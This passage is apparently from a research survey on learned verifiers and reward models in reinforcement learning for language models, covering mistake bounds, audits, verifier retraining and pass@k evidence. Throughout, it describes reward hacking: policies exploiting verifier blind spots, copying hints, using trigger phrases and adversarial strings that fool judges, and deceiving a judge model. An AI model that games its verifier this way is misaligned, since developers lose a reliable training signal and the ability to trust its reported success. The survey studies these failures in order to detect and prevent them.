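Classes with more structure need far fewer examples. Suppose a trace is valid if it uses only permitted axioms, and the learner doesn't know which of 20 possible axioms are permitted. There are 2^20, or about a million, candidate rulebooks. The algorithm accepts a trace exactly when every axiom in it has appeared in a correct solution, and it needs a number of examples proportional to 20 rather than a million. Balcan and colleagues prove this for every class that is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two verifiers in the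 class, the verifier that accepts only what both accept is also in the class.

### Why the coin-toss argument still holds

In the coin-toss argument, half of the tile arguments were correct under labelling f and the other half under g. A verifier that rejects them all has an error rate of 5% under either labelling. The two rates add up to 10%, as the proof requires, but all the errors are false rejections. Trustable verification with many correct solutions uses this approach, which rules out false acceptances but does not limit the total number of errors on unfamiliar answers.

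When each problem has few correct solutions, the learner avoids support mismatch in a different way. The list of correct solutions for each sampled problem determines the label of every possible trace, so no trace for those problems lies outside the labelled data. The learner only has to generalise to new problems from the same distribution. The assumption that the distribution of problems stays the same suits reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of problems, because optimisation changes the solutions but not the problems. It would fail for a policy that writes its own problems.

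The other assumptions are harder to meet. If no candidate is perfect, Balcan and colleagues can still guarantee an error rate within ε of the best candidate's, both for simple verification and for trustable verification with few correct solutions. For the million candidates in the table, this guarantee requires about 96,000 examples instead of 920. But if the best candidate fails on 5% of problems, the learned verifier may fail on 7%, and a policy can search for the faulty traces that pass on those problems. The rule that accepts only what all remaining candidates accept is guaranteed to be sound only if one candidate is perfect. Otherwise, they may all accept the same faulty trace, as the members of an ensemble might.

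The theorems for problems with few correct solutions also require a finite set of possible steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible steps of 20 tokens. This hardly affects the number of problems needed, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible steps. But no computer could create a negative example for each possible step. A developer could use a sample of wrong steps instead, but the guarantee would then cover only wrong steps like those in the sample.

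### Counting mistakes instead of assuming a distribution

Balcan and colleagues (2026) also drop the assumption that problems come from a fixed distribution. The verifier judges traces one at a time, in any order. After each verdict, an expert reveals the position of the first faulty step, and the verifier updates. The policy may adapt to each verdict, even adversarially. Because there is no fixed distribution over which to define an error rate, the theory bounds the total number of mistakes instead.

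A soundness mistake means accepting a faulty step, and a completeness mistake means rejecting a valid one. If both count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so a verifier that starts with a million makes at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each completeness mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, so the verifier may make 999,999 of these mistakes. In general, for a set H of candidates, the limit is of order log |H| in the first case and exactly |H| − 1 in the second.

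The gap narrows quickly if the verifier may make a few soundness mistakes. For a budget of k, Balcan and colleagues bound the total by the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For a million candidates this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
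| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 4 | 42 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

The effect of allowing soundness mistakes varies widely between classes. In the class that forces 999,999 mistakes, each candidate rejects exactly one trace. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake can accept everything until it wrongly accepts the faulty trace, and it makes no other mistake. For classes closed under intersection, a perfectly sound verifier already achieves the lowest possible total number of mistakes. In another example, valid steps are vectors that combine the vectors given in the problem with one hidden vector in d dimensions. A verifier allowed fewer than d − 1 soundness mistakes may keep making completeness mistakes forever, while one allowed d − 1 can keep its total to d − 1 mistakes of both kinds.

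How many soundness mistakes to risk depends on how much harm they do. With 1,000 candidates that each reject one trace, risking a false acceptance is worthwhile unless it does more harm than 999 false rejections. Reinforcement learning makes false acceptances harmful because, as *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, it can make a highly rewarded faulty step very common. If the verifier rejects a valid step once, the policy may only need another attempt, but a verifier that keeps rejecting a new strategy will prevent the policy from learning it.

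A limit on the number of mistakes does not show when they will happen. A verifier that has judged 100,000 traces correctly may still make all 19 of its possible mistakes, because the policy may not yet have written anything on which the candidates disagree. If the policy then finds a new strategy, the verifier could make several mistakes in a row. The limit also holds only if the expert corrects each mistake before the verifier judges the next trace. If the developer updates the verifier only after a training step with 8,000 answers, the same mistake could be rewarded thousands of times but count as only one mistake in the theory.

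### Learning from its own verdicts or from an expert's

Balcan and colleagues also use the verifier to improve a policy without retraining it. A policy that writes a valid next step half the time completes a 20-step trace without error about once in a million attempts. A verifier can instead reject each faulty step so that the policy retries it. With a perfect verifier and up to 16 attempts per step, the policy has at most a 1% chance of failing to finish. With a learned verifier, the system returns either a trace or "I don't know", and the share of problems for which it returns a faulty trace depends on the verifier's limit on soundness mistakes.

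This result requires that any valid beginning can be continued to a full solution, so the expert must also reject steps that are true but do not lead to one. It also assumes that the policy's weights are fixed. The policy may react to the verdicts on earlier steps, but the guarantee for the combined system does not cover a policy that is still being trained with reinforcement learning.

To train the verifier, the developer runs it together with the policy and has the expert correct the verifier's mistakes. A passive method that takes less effort would record the policy working with the expert and train the verifier to copy the expert's verdicts. Balcan and colleagues prove that the passive method can be much worse. The expert never rejects a valid step, so the recordings don't show what the policy does after a wrongful rejection. A learned verifier will sometimes reject valid steps, and the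 policy may respond with steps that no recording contains.

The proof uses a policy that draws its steps from two pools. The small pool contains n steps, about a third of them faulty, and the policy rarely uses it. The other pool is enormous and contains a single faulty step, which the recordings will almost certainly miss. After the verifier rejects a valid step, the policy proposes that faulty step half the time. A verifier trained on m recordings could avoid accepting it by rejecting all unfamiliar steps from the large pool, but nearly all of them are valid, so it would often be wrong. If it accepts unfamiliar steps, it will also accept the faulty one when rejecting a valid step from the small pool leads the policy to propose it.

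A passively trained verifier must therefore either reject valid steps at a constant rate, however large m is, or accept faulty ones at a rate of order n/m. Interactive training achieves a soundness error of order 1/m, ignoring logarithms, and a completeness error of order n/m. With n = 1,000 and a million training examples, and ignoring constants too, a passively trained verifier that avoids the constant rejection rate has a soundness error of 0.1%, compared with 0.0001% for an interactively trained one.

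The policy in the proof is contrived, since it reacts to a wrongful rejection by producing the one error the verifier can't recognise. But optimisation against a verifier does push a policy towards errors the verifier misses. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the researchers trained a step verifier on 10,000 recorded attempts and then optimised a policy against it. The verifier's reward kept rising while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell. They list drift from the training distribution and too little training data among the causes of such failures, so more passive data might also have helped.

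Updating the verifier during training does not always help. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a naively updated reward model soon fell to roughly chance accuracy, and the policy did worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Updates that balanced the training data worked better. The learner in the theory avoids this failure because it discards only candidates that have made a mistake and never restores them, but a neural network trained on recent data lacks this protection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also cites evidence that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a completely new one. This fits the point about timing, since a new policy can expose mistakes in the reward model that the old one did not.

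### New strategies made of familiar steps

The most hopeful argument about new strategies is that they may consist of familiar steps. A policy might solve a problem in a way that nobody has tried, using only substitutions, factorisations and case distinctions that the verifier has judged many times. The whole trace would have almost zero probability under P, but a verifier that checks one step at a time would only have to judge familiar steps.

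Balcan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which this argument is a theorem. A farmer must take three items across a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time, and some items can't be left alone together. There are 16 arrangements of farmer and items and 40 possible crossings. The learner doesn't know which crossings the rules permit, so there are 2^40 (about a trillion) possible sets of rules. A verifier that accepts only crossings already shown to be legal makes at most 40 mistakes, all false rejections. After that, it correctly judges every sequence of crossings, however long or original.

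Checking step by step also avoids the enormous density ratios of long answers, because only the frequencies of individual steps matter if validity depends on those steps. Suppose a verifier misjudges one step in 1,000, and the policy rearranges steps but uses each kind as often as before. A 20-step trace then contains a misjudged step at most 2% of the time. Optimisation could still make the misjudged steps more frequent, but the developer would have to monitor the frequencies of a limited number of steps instead of a vastly larger number of traces.

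Some evidence suggests that policies build new strategies from old parts. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies that required both remembering facts and using new information in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced new combined strategies only if the model had already mastered the two skills separately. Mastering the parts was not enough in *Select and Improve* (2026), where models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve longer chains, but models that had practised only the separate parts did not improve.

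Qu (2026) proposes in *Primitives and Paths* that the policy must occasionally produce a complete solution before reinforcement learning can reward it, which would explain both results. If a basic skill is missing, Qu expects ordinary reinforcement learning to struggle, and recommends supplying the skill through other training first. This would help developers of verifiers, because new kinds of steps would tend to arrive with new training data, which developers know they are adding.

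But a step that is familiar to the policy may still be new to the verifier. In the school example, a policy that combines Python with algebra uses two skills it has already mastered, but the verifier's training data contained no Python. The argument therefore holds only if P covers the steps the policy can write, which is a stronger condition than the policy having learned nothing new.

Trained step verifiers do transfer to some extent. In *RL of Thoughts* (2025), the scores of a verifier trained mainly on mathematics correlated with correctness on science and commonsense questions. *R-PRM* (2025) tested a verifier that writes out an analysis of each step before judging it. Its F1 score stayed above 60 on all unfamiliar problem sets, where most earlier step verifiers did poorly. An F1 score of 60 still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit, and neither result shows how the verifier would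 judge reasoning from a policy that had invented a new strategy.

Correct verdicts on steps are valuable if the developer can get them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) reports that adding a check on the steps to the reward raised pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, by 4–5% on problems that needed 15 to 20 operations. These problems were beyond the range of the training problems.

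### Steps that are themselves new

The tile argument joins a strip to a square, a step that appears in no algebraic solution. Two candidates may agree on every algebraic step and disagree on this one, so the coin-toss argument applies to this step as it did to the whole answer. A verifier that accepts only what all candidates accept will reject the tile argument until someone labels a correct example. A verifier that follows the majority may accept the tile argument, but may also accept a version that miscounts the corner.

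In the river puzzle, whether a crossing is legal depends only on the current arrangement, but the validity of a mathematical step often depends on much more of the trace. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "p", which may be a prime number in one solution and a probability in another, so steps that look alike can have different meanings. Similarly, the familiar step of dividing both sides by x − 1 is valid only if x cannot be 1, which may depend on something established ten steps earlier. Balcan and colleagues' definition allows for this, because their verifier takes the problem and all the preceding steps as input. But the number of possible contexts then grows with the length of the trace, and the verifier receives a new input whenever a familiar step appears in an unfamiliar context.

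Models also differ in the steps they tend to use. Zhu and colleagues gave several models a puzzle about the pairwise sums of five numbers. GPT-4o tended to analyse and calculate, a large Qwen model set up equations, and a small one could only try possibilities. A verifier trained on one model's steps may therefore do worse on another's. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by up to 7% when implicit reward models judged answers from a different policy. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that step verifiers performed unevenly across six patterns of reasoning, and suggests that existing training data represent some patterns poorly.

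Zhu and colleagues tried to make unfamiliar steps easier to judge by showing the verifier similar questions and steps from a database. The verifier's average F1 score over four sets of problems rose from 59.9 to 65.8. Similar questions accounted for most of the gain, and adding similar steps raised the score by only 0.8 points. The score improved most, by 9 points, on grade-school problems, which were the easiest set, so the examples may have helped for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. The method also can't supply an example of a step that nobody has recorded.

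Even a perfect check of each step can miss an error in the solution as a whole. If a problem asks for the sum of the first ten odd numbers, a trace could correctly add the first nine, get 81 and stop. Every step would be true, but the answer would be wrong. A proof by cases may likewise handle every case it considers correctly but leave one out. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that checking whether steps are valid doesn't establish that they answer the question, unless the expert's labels also cover progress towards a solution.

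A developer can sometimes deal with a new step by asking the policy to break it into smaller ones. In the tile argument, for example, the k-th strip has k tiles along one side and k − 1 along the other, which makes 2k − 1, the k-th odd number. Most of the argument then becomes algebra that the verifier can already check. The remaining step, that the strip fits around the square without gaps or overlaps, still needs a rule about shapes. Formal proof checkers apply this approach to whole proofs by requiring every step to come from a fixed set of rules.

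## What a verifier's own verdicts cannot reveal, and what audits add

The mistake bounds in the previous section assume an expert who corrects the verifier after every verdict. Most reinforcement learning runs have no such expert. The developer has only a log of questions, answers and verdicts, which might show that the acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 99%. Either the policy has learned to solve the problems, or it has learned to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin prove that the log alone can't settle which. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check supplies the reward.)

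They assume that the verifier stays the same throughout training and accepts every correct answer. Each answer is then correct, rejected, or wrong but accepted (a false acceptance). Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, but allowing for this would only add to the developer's uncertainty, so the limits below would still hold.

### How errors can crowd out correct answers

Suppose a policy has only three answers to the question about odd numbers. It writes tile argument X 30% of the time, tile argument Y 20% of the time, and a botched piece of algebra the other 50%. X miscounts the corner tiles, Y is correct, and the verifier accepts both. The policy has one adjustable score per answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Moya and colleagues show that under exact gradient ascent on the acceptance rate a, the logarithm of the ratio of X to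 Y changes at the rate

(1 − a) × (probability of X − probability of Y).

X earns no more reward than Y, but it starts out more common, so training raises its score faster. With these starting values, Y rises to about 28% and then declines. By the time acceptance reaches 99%, Y has fallen to 17% and X is at 82%. The ideal policy under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio of X to Y at three to two.

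In a neural network the answers also share parameters, so an update that favours one answer changes others. Let w be the share of errors among accepted answers. For each of the three groups, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. The share w grows exactly when

(s_error − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + w × |s_error − s_correct|² > 0.

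Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. This might happen if correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors longer still. The second term, hack bias, comes from the reward that errors already receive. It is never negative, and it increases with w if the gradients stay the same, so errors can reinforce themselves.

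Negative leakage can keep errors from growing while they are rare. Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a policy chooses among 48 answers to each of eight prompts, with each answer described by four numbers. In their main set-up, the leakage starts at −1 and the squared distance in the second term at 4, so w initially grows only if it is above 25%. When errors began as 10% of accepted answers, acceptance and correctness rose together. When they began as 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout, although acceptance kept rising. The simulation also varied the leakage by changing only the features of the rejected answers. From the same 30% start, correctness began to fall early when the leakage was +1 and didn't fall at all when it was −3.

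Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found a similar pattern in language models. They trained policies on decimal arithmetic with a checker rigged to accept any answer that contained a chosen phrase. Among phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers, those that were common at the start made accuracy collapse, while those that were rare became rarer and did no harm. To use the growth condition as a warning, a developer would need w and separate gradients for correct answers and errors, which the log doesn't contain.

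### Why the log cannot expose accepted errors

The example with X and Y shows why. Nothing in the run depended on which argument was correct, since the policy sampled answers, the verifier accepted X and Y, and the update used only those verdicts. The same log is therefore compatible with very different histories:

| Correct arguments | Correct answers at the start | Correct answers at 99% acceptance |
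|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 50% | 99% |
| X only | 30% | 82% |
| Y only | 20% | 17% |

The general proof is by induction on training steps. It compares two runs, one under each of two labellings that agree with the verifier's rejections but differ on which accepted answers are correct. Both runs start from the same policy and use the same random choices. Their first answers are the same, so the verdicts and updates are the same, and so are the answers at every later step. The two logs are therefore identical, even if they include every parameter, probability and gradient. If the random choices vary, the log still has the same distribution under both labellings.

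No monitor can therefore tell from the log whether any accepted answers are wrong. An alarm that goes off in 90% of runs with accepted errors also goes off in 90% of the matching runs where every accepted answer is correct.

Telling the monitor that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help it identify them. Swapping the correct and incorrect labels of all accepted answers leaves the log unchanged, and some accepted answers are still wrong. As in the two-labellings argument from the proofs about unseen answers, the monitor's probabilities of mislabelling a given answer under the two labellings add up to 1. Here, though, the policy may have written the answer thousands of times. More sampling doesn't help, because the verifier gives the same verdict each time.

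Adding a correction to each update doesn't require identifying the errors, but no correction computed from the log is guaranteed to work. Moya and colleagues require the correction to make accepted errors less probable without making correct answers less probable. If only Y is correct, it must lower the probability of X but not of Y, and if only X is correct, it must do the reverse. A correction computed from the log would be the same in both cases.

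The KL penalty is one such correction. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of accepted errors can differ from its value in the reference model by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. But the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference even when training has made the correct argument more common, so it also works against improvements.

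These limits apply only to methods with no other source of knowledge about correctness. Anyone who knows some geometry could read X and find the miscounted corner, and a language model might too. The evidence on language models as monitors is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model looked for cheating in synthetic coding tasks. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts, but for cheating that depended on the meaning of the task, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4. In another study, an auditing agent that couldn't see the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge.

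### How an audit changes the update

An audit shows whether an accepted answer is correct, which rules out every labelling that disagrees with the result. If an audit shows that X is wrong, the only remaining possibilities are the last row of the table and the case where Y is also wrong. The developer then knows to make X less probable.

The obvious correction subtracts a multiple of h, the gradient of the total probability of audited errors. If the multiple is 1, this amounts to withdrawing the reward from those errors. But X and Y are both about tiles, and an update that makes X rarer may make Y rarer as well. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that would change the acceptance rate. If g is the gradient of that rate, their projected correction is

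−λ × (h − ((g · h)/(g · g)) g),

where λ sets the strength. The correction leaves the current growth of acceptance unchanged. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so whatever probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

The theorem requires the audits to cover every accepted error to which the policy gives positive probability. If the correction is also strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors, accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common at that moment. If the conditions hold throughout training, the share of errors at time t satisfies

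w(t) ≤ w(0)e^(−rt) + (D/4r)(1 − e^(−rt)),

where D is an upper limit on the verifier's push and r measures the strength of the correction. With D = 1 and r = 5, the limit settles at 5%. The theorem assumes exact gradients and exact labels, and with false rejections a fall in errors would no longer guarantee a rise in correct answers.

Full coverage is not feasible for a language model, but random audits can estimate the same correction. If the developer audits each accepted answer with probability 25% and counts each error found four times, the estimate is right on average. It may be far off in any one batch, and it doesn't account for kinds of answers that the developer never audits. In the simulations, auditing a small fixed subset of answers left many errors at the end of training, while auditing more of them brought the errors close to zero.

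### Tests on a language model

Moya and colleagues then tried the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a key for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair but a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted a wrong answer whenever the model copied the hint. They first taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 answers per round. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

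| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Plain correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Plain correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

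With a quarter of accepted answers audited, the projected correction needed only 72 audits per run on average. The projection made little difference in the end, but it sped up learning. With full auditing, the projected correction reached 98.1% correct on a separate set of prompts after ten rounds, compared with 90.0% for the plain correction.

The test favoured audits because more than half of the accepted answers were errors at the start. Even a few audits found plenty of them. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 were an error, 72 random audits would have about a 7% chance of finding any. An unfamiliar strategy usually starts out rare, and random audits may miss its errors until training has made them common.

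Choosing what to audit can help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of policies that learned from their own majority votes. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

Egashira and colleagues tested a cruder kind of audit, in which a perfect checker replaced the faulty one for every answer in some training steps. When the fault had only made accuracy level off too early, using the perfect checker every ten steps mostly restored normal progress. Other faults caused training to collapse, such as accepting any answer that contained the word "python". In those cases, using the perfect checker every ten steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect checker every two steps. In most cases the policy kept writing the phrase that triggered acceptance and learned to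 combine it with correct reasoning. If the perfect checks stopped, the faulty checker would accept every answer from such a policy, right or wrong.

### Retraining the verifier on the latest answers

The developer can also retrain the verifier on audited answers to bring P closer to Q. The correctness labels should cover rejected answers too, since the verifier may be rejecting a valid new strategy.

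How well this works depends on how fast the policy changes. Suppose the developer labels 1,000 answers at each retraining, and tile arguments triple in frequency between one retraining and the next. Once they make up 0.3% of answers, a sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. With samples taken at 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.7% and 8.1%, the verifier would have trained on about 120 tile arguments before they reached 10% of answers. If they instead went from one in ten million to 10% between two retrainings, the verifier would have to judge all of them without any labelled examples.

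Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this kind with small models. In each round they collected pairs of responses from the latest policy on 1,000 instructions and used a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. The retrained reward models became harder to exploit, but the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth whatever the design. Training on the pooled data from all rounds worked much better than training on the latest data alone. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also safer, because policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation. The experiments tested preferences rather than correctness, but pooling data makes sense for verifiers too, because a verifier retrained only on tile arguments might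 lose its ability to judge algebra, and the policy could then return to old errors.

Retraining can make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy determines the data on which the reward model next trains. In one simulation, the reward model was a small network that kept only the latest 50 examples. The policy first moved towards the best output and then drifted away, even though the labels were accurate. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger model helped considerably.

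The proposed remedy adjusts each answer's score by an estimate of how much the score would change if the reward model were trained on that answer. Training on an overrated answer would lower its score, so the adjustment reduces the policy's incentive to produce it. In a test with a one-billion-parameter language model, a version that based this estimate on true preferences beat ordinary retraining in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. A version that estimated the change from the last two reward models won 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Only the second version would be practical, and its advantage is small.

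Another approach retrains on the old labels, weighted by density ratio to match the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports clear improvements on summarisation and chatbot tasks. This saves labelling but can't help with a strategy that is missing from the old data.

### Training policy and verifier together

Some recent systems update the verifier at every step, which closes the gap that opens between retrainings. *V₁* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to judge them, and labels each new program by running tests on it. The verifier always learns from the current policy's answers, but this creates new ways to cheat. If the verifier earns rewards for judging pairs of wrong programs, the model may start writing empty programs because they are easy to judge. *RL Tango* (2025) had a different problem early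 in training, when nearly all answers were wrong and the verifier drifted towards rejecting everything. Giving more weight to the rarer label counteracted this.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also uses one model as both policy and verifier, and trains the verifier on labelled examples and recent outputs. This training did not fully stop reward inflation, because an update that makes the verifier more lenient towards the policy's answers also raises the policy's reward. The system needed a separate penalty for accepting failed answers.

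Frequent updates help little if the labels are wrong. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) train one model as both policy and verifier without outside labels. When most of the model's answers to a question agree, the majority answer serves as the label for training the verifier. When the answers are scattered, the verifier picks the one to treat as correct, and its picks beat the majority vote by up to about 5 percentage points. But the method still depends on the majority being right often enough to train the verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found the majority wrong on about 26% of problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on 73% of the harder problems from the 2024 AIME, a US competition. In a separate run that used majority votes as rewards, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while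 the reward kept rising.

### Labels for answers that are hard to judge

Even accurate labels cover only the errors that someone has found. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short strings that made language-model judges accept wrong answers, then retrained the judges on those strings. The average number of false acceptances during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses caused by false acceptances no longer occurred. A new search still found strings that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

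The labeller must also be able to judge the new strategy. An answer key labels a tile argument as easily as an algebraic one, but it checks only the final number. Labelling a proof requires following the argument, and developers often use a stronger model for this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of frontier models to check the verdicts of two training verifiers on medical and scientific answers. The policy's quality peaked at step 200 with the weaker verifier but improved until training ended with the stronger one. The panel still found wrongly credited criteria throughout both runs. But the panel applied the same written criteria as the verifiers, and Gupta and Joshi report that judges without those criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

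A stronger judge can also be fooled. In another study in their survey, policies trained against reasoning models learned to write answers that deceived the judge whose verdicts served as the standard of truth. Retraining the verifier on that judge's labels would have taught it the same mistakes.

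## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning produces outputs beyond the starting model

Support mismatch matters in practice only if policies begin to produce new kinds of answers. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how often reinforcement learning makes them do so. Some hold that training mostly reweights, making the starting model's better answers more frequent without adding new ones. Others hold that training can build strategies that the starting model practically never produced. The experiments on both sides use models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest in use.

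### What pass@k can detect

Researchers usually test this by drawing k answers to each problem from both the starting model and the trained policy, then comparing the share of problems for which each produces at least one correct answer. This share reflects reliability at k = 1, but with k in the thousands it comes closer to measuring how many of the problems a model can solve at all. If the starting model scores lower at k = 1 but matches the trained policy at large k, training has probably only made correct answers that the starting model could already produce more likely.

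Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%, so its average pass@1 is 25.5% and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 nearly doubles to 50%, while pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

The test can't show that a model has zero probability of solving a problem, even if all k samples fail. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 1,024 samples 36% of the time. After 1,024 failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. A training run may draw millions of answers, so a strategy that appears in 0.3% of them could occur thousands of times and earn rewards.

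Success at large k can also be misleading. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 8,192 attempts with a probability of 99.97%. Wu and colleagues, who used sampling budgets of this size, acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect their counts, since many benchmarks check only the final answer.

### Evidence that training mostly reweights

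Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their trained policies outperformed the starting models when k, the number of answers sampled per problem, was small, but the advantage disappeared at large k.

Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem, because an average can hide which problems a policy gained and which it lost. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained policy solved it within the sampling budget, and as lost if only the starting model did. The budget was 4,096 or 8,192 samples for most mathematics problems, between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks, and 256 for the OLMo model. The two percentage columns below, calculated from their counts, account for how many problems each model could have gained or lost.

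| Trained policy | Gained | Lost | Gained, as share of problems the starting model missed | Lost, as share of problems it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Losses exceed gains in every row. If training had changed nothing, luck in sampling would produce roughly equal numbers of each. Luck can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, although it could easily explain 23 against 16. The percentages support the reweighting view less strongly. The starting models already solved most of the problems, so more problems could be lost than gained, and in four of the five rows the rate of gains is at least as high as the rate of losses.

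A trained policy's lead over its starting model at the first attempt can disappear or reverse when both get more attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL policy answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the policy scored 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the policy reached only 30% and the starting model 40%.

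Further training doesn't have to narrow coverage. Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked solutions, so it can bring in solutions from outside, whereas reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy itself writes. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning scored higher at one attempt, 40.8% against 36.0%. At 256 attempts it scored 55.2%, below both supervised fine-tuning (66.9%) and the starting model (63.2%).

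*OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests what kind of novelty training produces, using three kinds of problems: harder problems of a familiar type, problems that require combining skills learned separately, and problems where the familiar method fails and an unusual one is needed. Reinforcement learning on Qwen models helped considerably with harder problems of a familiar type, little with combinations, and hardly at all with problems that needed an unusual method.

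The strongest negative result comes from *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (November 2026), in which Ma and Anand (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to write programs that turn one coloured grid into another, given three examples. The programs are written in a small language of 119 operations, which the model could not use before Ma and Anand taught it. A depth-1 program applies a single operation, and a depth-2 program applies a second operation to the result of the first. Ma and Anand filtered out depth-2 programs that a single operation could replace, such as two mirror flips that amount to a half turn.

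The model was first taught only depth-1 programs. It then wrote no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 depth-2 tasks. After reinforcement learning in each of four configurations, its pass@64 on depth-2 tasks was still 1% or less. Since all 256,000 initial attempts failed, the model's average success rate before reinforcement learning was very probably below one in 85,000. At such a rate, 64 samples for each of the 500 tasks would yield fewer than 0.4 correct programs on average, so reinforcement learning had almost no correct programs to reward.

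Adding 100 depth-2 programs to the supervised training gave a starting model with a pass@64 of 20.4%. Reinforcement learning raised this by 2.1 percentage points, but the gain was no longer detectable at k = 512. With 250 depth-2 programs, the starting model reached 35.2%, and reinforcement learning made no detectable difference at any k. Giving partial credit for partly correct programs didn't help either.

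Ma and Anand mostly had the model answer without written reasoning. They also tried artificial reasoning traces and got the same outcome, but they didn't test free-form reasoning with backtracking or training methods that reward exploration. Their result is convincing for the settings they tested, but it may not carry over to policies that reason at length.

### Evidence for strategies the starting model lacked

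The clearest case of a policy surpassing its starting model comes from a controlled study from July 2026, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew all of its training data. A grammar specifies which strings each letter can expand into, for example b into dff. The pretraining data consisted of chains of random steps, each of which expanded one letter or contracted one string back into its letter.

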